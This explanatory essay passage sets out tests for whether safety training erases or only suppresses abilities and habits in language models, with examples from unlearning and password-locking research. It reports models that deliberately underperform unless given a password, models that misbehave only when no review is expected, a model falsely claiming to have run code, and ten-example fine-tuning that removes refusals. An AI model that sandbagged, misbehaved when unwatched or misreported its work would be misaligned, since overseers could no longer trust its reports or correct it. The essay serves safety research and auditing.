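The second row would confirm Campos's claim about trained guardrails, and the third would refute it. A rise of 6 points without guardrails would mean that the guardrails caused about 4 of the original 10. The versions would need the same training in all other respects. Researchers would also have to count plain refusals separately, because guardrails are meant to produce refusals, and a score that counted every refusal as misalignment would automatically confirm the claim.

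Campos also wants OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate what share of recent critical cyber incidents involved their own models. Each company would double its figure to approximate the share for all closed models, and he would remove the trained cyber safeguards if the doubled figure passed 50%. Doubling works only if the two companies have similar shares. The result also wouldn't show how many attacks the safeguards had prevented. If closed models were involved in 60 of 100 incidents with safeguards in place, there might have been 70 or 600 such incidents without them.

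## Tests that separate suppression from shaping

In July 2023, three computer scientists from Stanford and Berkeley published results suggesting that GPT-4 had lost an ability within months. They gave the March and June versions 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of right answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Some users saw this as proof of a decline they had already noticed.

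In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% and one that always answered no would score 0%. They then tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and that only their usual answer had changed. In the replies they examined, the March version listed the primes it needed to divide by, then said that none was a factor without doing the divisions.

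Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) revised their study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, adding 500 composite numbers to balance the primes in the test set. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is about chance. The June version classified almost 99% of the numbers as composite.

Even the 84% is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes. It got 98% of the primes right but only 70% of the composites, and about two-thirds of the composites in the range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded these easy numbers, which probably explains why the March version did much worse on their composites.

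Still, the June version had changed in a way that mattered to users. The prompt told both versions to think step by step, but the March version's replies averaged 638 characters and the June version's only 4, about the length of "[No]". The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made no real difference to the June version's. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later summarised their findings in slides as a change of behaviour in response to certain prompts, with no evidence of lost capability. Such a change could still be a real loss for someone whose prompts had stopped working.

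Nobody outside OpenAI could establish the cause. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that a push for safety might have affected other abilities. Kapoor suggested that later training data might have contained fewer primes.

### What each outcome predicts

A test can separate the possible outcomes of safety training only if its results would differ between them. In the table, erasure and blocking apply to an ability that seems to have disappeared, such as translating into Welsh, while shaping and masking apply to a habit that training was meant to replace, such as flattery.

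| Test | Erasure of an ability | Blocking of an ability | Shaping of a habit | Masking of a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts and examples | Scores stay low | Ordinary prompts fail, but an unusual one may work | The old habit appears only on request | The old habit returns unasked when prompts don't resemble the training |
| Light fine-tuning | Little gain on new questions | Large gain on new questions | The new habit survives unrelated training | Unrelated training can bring the old habit back |
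| Speed of relearning | As slow as in a model that never had the skill | Much faster | The old habit is slow to return | The old habit returns quickly |
| Recognition | The model can't pick out a right answer | It picks out right answers but doesn't produce them | It recognises the old habit | The same, so the test doesn't help |
| Internal comparison | The features behind the ability are gone | They remain but don't affect the answer | The old cause no longer affects answers | The old cause is still active |
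| Untrained situations | The ability is missing everywhere | It is missing wherever something triggers the block | The new habit carries over | The old habit reappears |

These are clear-cut cases, and a real model can show a mixture of them. Each test can also give a misleading result.

### Different prompts and examples

The easiest test is to ask the model the same questions in several wordings, with and without worked examples. If a plain request restores the old behaviour, training has only changed the model's default behaviour.

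Researchers often try this test on unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose chosen knowledge, because they know what the model is supposed to have forgotten. Doshi and Stickland (2024) examined two unlearning methods in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They found that rewording the questions in simple ways, or putting five examples before them, could raise accuracy more than tenfold on knowledge that would have seemed erased on an ordinary test.

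A prompt that draws out an ability can show that the ability survives, as long as the prompt doesn't supply it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, give the example of translating French words into English. A fair prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. If a prompt fails, the model may still have the ability, because an untried prompt might work.

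### Light fine-tuning

If no prompt brings out a skill, researchers can train the model briefly on examples of it, then test the model on questions it couldn't learn to answer from those examples alone. A large improvement after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and retrained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. They then tested the models on other such facts, which nobody could guess from the first group. For knowledge from pre-training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining couldn't have taught them those other facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

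The same approach works for losses that nobody intended. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions, it could answer nearly all of the other half. Even at the end of training on the new people, retraining it this way brought accuracy back to 96%.

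Zheng and colleagues found that safety behaviour can disappear and return. Training Llama 2 on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity lowered its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals raised it back to about 99%. A tendency to refuse can therefore remain in the weights after the model stops refusing, much as a forbidden ability can remain when the model no longer shows it.

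To check whether light fine-tuning reliably reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject usually unlocked performance in others as well. When the researchers had no good examples, they could only reward correct answers, and how well this worked depended on how bad the locked model's visible answers were. It worked well for programming but poorly for maths, where the model produced too few correct solutions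 to reward. Light fine-tuning can therefore miss an ability the model still has.

Password-locked models may also make the test look more reliable than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a lock is easy to break, success may be due more to the weak lock than to a strong method. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning might be harder to unlock. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Safety training usually comes after pre-training, so the models locked afterwards may be the closer comparison.

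### Speed of relearning

Light fine-tuning can also teach a skill from scratch. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning, and that scores can rise with training in both cases. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way. For each training example, they take the penalty for the model's prediction just before it learns from that example and subtract the final model's average penalty on new examples:

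absorbed information = sum over examples of (penalty before learning from the example − final average penalty).

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-choice questions, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.5 bits. If the loss falls steadily over 10 examples for one model and over 1,000 for the other, the first absorbs about 7.5 bits of information and the second about 750. These figures are invented, but a gap that large would suggest that the first model already had most of the skill. Early progress can be misleading because a model may first learn only the format of the answers, which Donoway and colleagues treat as distinct from learning the skill.

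The best comparison is with a model that never had the skill. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines unlearning as successful when the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Harmless fine-tuning shouldn't make such a model produce the forgotten content, but it often does after unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) likewise compares relearning curves with those of models trained on data without the skill.

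*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows how larger models perform when knowledge is absent rather than suppressed. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when each possible answer was scored separately.

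The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the subject. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Unrelated articles couldn't have taught the subject, so circuit breaking had blocked the knowledge.

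These experiments also showed how other abilities can be mistaken for hidden knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant facts in the prompt, the filtered models used them well. On a standard four-choice test of the subject, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores too, perhaps because it helped them exploit such shortcuts, so a higher score after fine-tuning does not always mean that a model has recovered knowledge.

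Slow relearning can also be misleading. *UNO* (2025) tested unlearning in image generators. On pictures of handwritten digits, models retrained without the forgotten class learned it more fully than the unlearned models did, but on pictures of faces, the unlearned models recovered more. A model that relearns a skill more slowly than one that never had it may have an added obstacle to learning, which doesn't show that it has lost the knowledge.

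### Recognising an answer and producing it

In another test, researchers show the model several answers, ask it which is right, and compare its choice with what it writes itself. A model that picks out right answers but doesn't write them has kept at least part of the ability.

Recognition usually requires less than production, so passing a recognition test doesn't show that the whole ability survives. Most people can recognise a good sonnet without being able to write one. A model can also fail out of habit, as may have happened with Dierking and colleagues' one-sided Llama models, which recognised both sides again after a little training. The order of the options and the correct option should both vary between questions. Otherwise the test repeats the mistake with the primes.

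### Comparing models from the inside

Researchers with access to a model's weights from before and after safety training can give both versions the same text and compare their internal states. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2026) examined the internal layers of image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, after applying 12 unlearning methods. Most methods had changed how the network chose the label but left meaningful features of the forgotten images in its intermediate layers. The researchers could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information. Language models may behave differently, but the result shows why testing only a model's final answers is not enough to tell whether training removed a capability or suppressed it.

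Tools for comparing models can also show differences that don't exist. A crosscoder is a network that learns one shared list of features for two models and shows which model uses each feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma 2 model. A crosscoder trained the standard way marked some concepts as unique to the chat version although both versions had them. A different training method greatly reduced the problem. Without it, researchers could mistake an ability inherited from the base model for one that post-training created.

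A feature can also be present without affecting the answers, so changing the internal state and observing the effect gives better evidence. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in a model trained on facts about two groups of invented people. They fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly declined, although the model never saw those facts again.

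Palit and colleagues explain this by separating two changes to the internal state for each old fact:

new state = old state + shift shared by all facts + change specific to this fact.

Early in training, the shared shift pushes every answer towards those in the new data. It hides the old facts but leaves most of the differences between them intact. As the model learns the new facts, the shift shrinks and many old facts become accessible again, so a single test can make a temporary loss look permanent. The specific changes, however, keep growing and cause the lasting loss. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse, which is good evidence that the facts had been hidden.

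### Looking for masked habits

Testing a model in situations its training didn't cover can expose masking, but researchers don't always know which situations would bring the old habit back. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require finding those situations. They train a model on obvious examples of a bad habit but allow only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the habit in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model without it.

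To test this, the researchers made five models with different hidden habits. One failed to warn users about obvious dangers, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its reply. Each model had a control that behaved well regardless. The researchers couldn't tell the models from their controls using ten kinds of prompt designed to expose hidden behaviour. They then trained each model and its control on 450 examples of the relevant habit, with 5% of the weights free to change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit came to show it more strongly than its control.

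The method also worked on a habit that the researchers hadn't planted. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B to claim it had run code when it hadn't. The search had found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained it on each behaviour and calculated

recovered share = score with few weights free to change / score with all of them free.

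When 5% of the trainable weights were allowed to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two. The model learned nothing when too few weights could change, and the difference did not show when all of them could.

A negative result is still hard to interpret. When Kane and colleagues compared the five models, all struggled to learn laziness, including the one with hidden laziness. An auditor must also suspect a particular habit before building a dataset for it. The researchers didn't compare their method with other approaches in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

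### The necessary controls

None of these tests can show that safety training caused a loss without a suitable comparison. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 safety conversations and its maths score falls. Training on any 10,000 conversations might have had the same effect. To check, the developer should train a second copy of the starting model on 10,000 harmless conversations, with the same settings and number of steps. The answers in the two datasets should also be similar in length and style. If the safety data contains one-line refusals and the control data contains long explanations, the comparison measures the effect of short answers as well as safety content.

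The versions must then take the same test under the same conditions, including temperature, length limit and number of attempts. Using a single prompt for all of them can be unfair, because a base model may need examples showing that it should answer, while an assistant may need conversation formatting. Researchers should instead write a set of prompts in advance, try all of them on every version, and choose the best prompt for each version using separate practice questions. They should also report the score on the ordinary prompt, since most users will never search for a better one.

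Researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Suppose a control model answers 200 of 400 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, while the safety-trained model answers 140 correctly and 200 incorrectly, and refuses 60. The safety-trained model scores 15 percentage points lower but makes no more errors. It may still have been unable to answer the questions it refused, so researchers should retest it on those questions with its refusal behavior removed.

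The scoring should also distinguish wrong answers from unwanted formatting. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the June version had added text around the code and that the score didn't check whether the code itself was correct. The added text would still be a real problem for someone whose software ran the replies automatically, but it wouldn't show that the model had become worse at programming.

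### A worked diagnosis

The following figures are invented. A developer tests four versions of a model on 400 questions that require one skill. The first column of scores shows how each version did with its best fair prompt. The second shows how each did after all four received the same light fine-tuning, on questions that the fine-tuning did not cover.

| Version | Best fair prompt | After light fine-tuning |
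|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 61% |
| Control with equal non-safety training | 50% | 59% |
| Safety-trained model | 35% | 58% |
| Model that never learned the skill | not needed | 20% |

The safety-trained model scores 25 points below the base model, and the control scores 10 points below it. So 10 points of the loss come from further training itself, and the other 15 come from the safety content. Someone who compared only the base and safety-trained models would have attributed all 25 points to the safety content.

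After light fine-tuning, the safety-trained model scores nearly as well as the other two versions that once had the skill. The model that never learned the skill reaches only 20%, so the fine-tuning was too brief to teach the skill from scratch. Most of the loss therefore came from blocking. The ability was still in the weights, but fair prompts couldn't bring it out. The control's recovery from 50% to 59% shows that ordinary training had blocked some of the ability too.

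Other results would have led to different conclusions. If the safety-trained model had reached only 38%, most of its loss would look like erasure, or like a block that this fine-tuning couldn't remove. If the model that never learned the skill had reached 57%, the fine-tuning would have taught the skill, and we couldn't tell from the recovery what the safety-trained model had kept. If a better prompt alone had raised the safety-trained model to 58%, safety training would have changed its default behavior, but users could still have accessed the skill.

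The remaining gap of 3 points between the base model and the safety-trained model may be noise. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 400 questions and a score near 60%, it is about 2.5 points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 3.5 points, so a gap of 3 is unremarkable, while the gap of 15 points before fine-tuning is far too large to dismiss. The developer would need more than 2,000 questions for a 3-point gap to reach two standard errors. Comparing the versions question by question can reduce that number, since all of them take the same test.

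Two copies of a model trained on the same data in a different order can score differently, and adding more test questions wouldn't remove that variation. The developer should repeat both the safety training and the control training several times before treating a small gap as a real loss.

### What outsiders can't test

With only a released model, outsiders can show that an ability survives by finding a prompt that brings it out. If they fail, they can't tell whether safety training erased the ability, blocked it, or had nothing to do with its absence. They would need the base model to find out whether the ability was there before post-training.

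Isolating the effect of safety training also requires a helpful-only version, and companies rarely give outsiders either model. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is harder to find a model's abilities through prompts when laboratories give access only to versions already trained for harmlessness.

Older versions of a released model can also become unavailable. At the time of the dispute over primes, OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Researchers who found a loss later might have had no older version to compare with.

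Outside auditors could run some of these tests through fine-tuning services, without companies releasing the weights. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt these services to let auditors choose how many weights to train. This would help auditors look for hidden abilities and habits, but they would still need earlier versions of the model to find out which stage of training hid them.

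For open models with published data, outsiders can repeat the post-training with and without its safety examples. That experiment is affordable mainly for small models, and its result may not hold for the much larger models that most people use.
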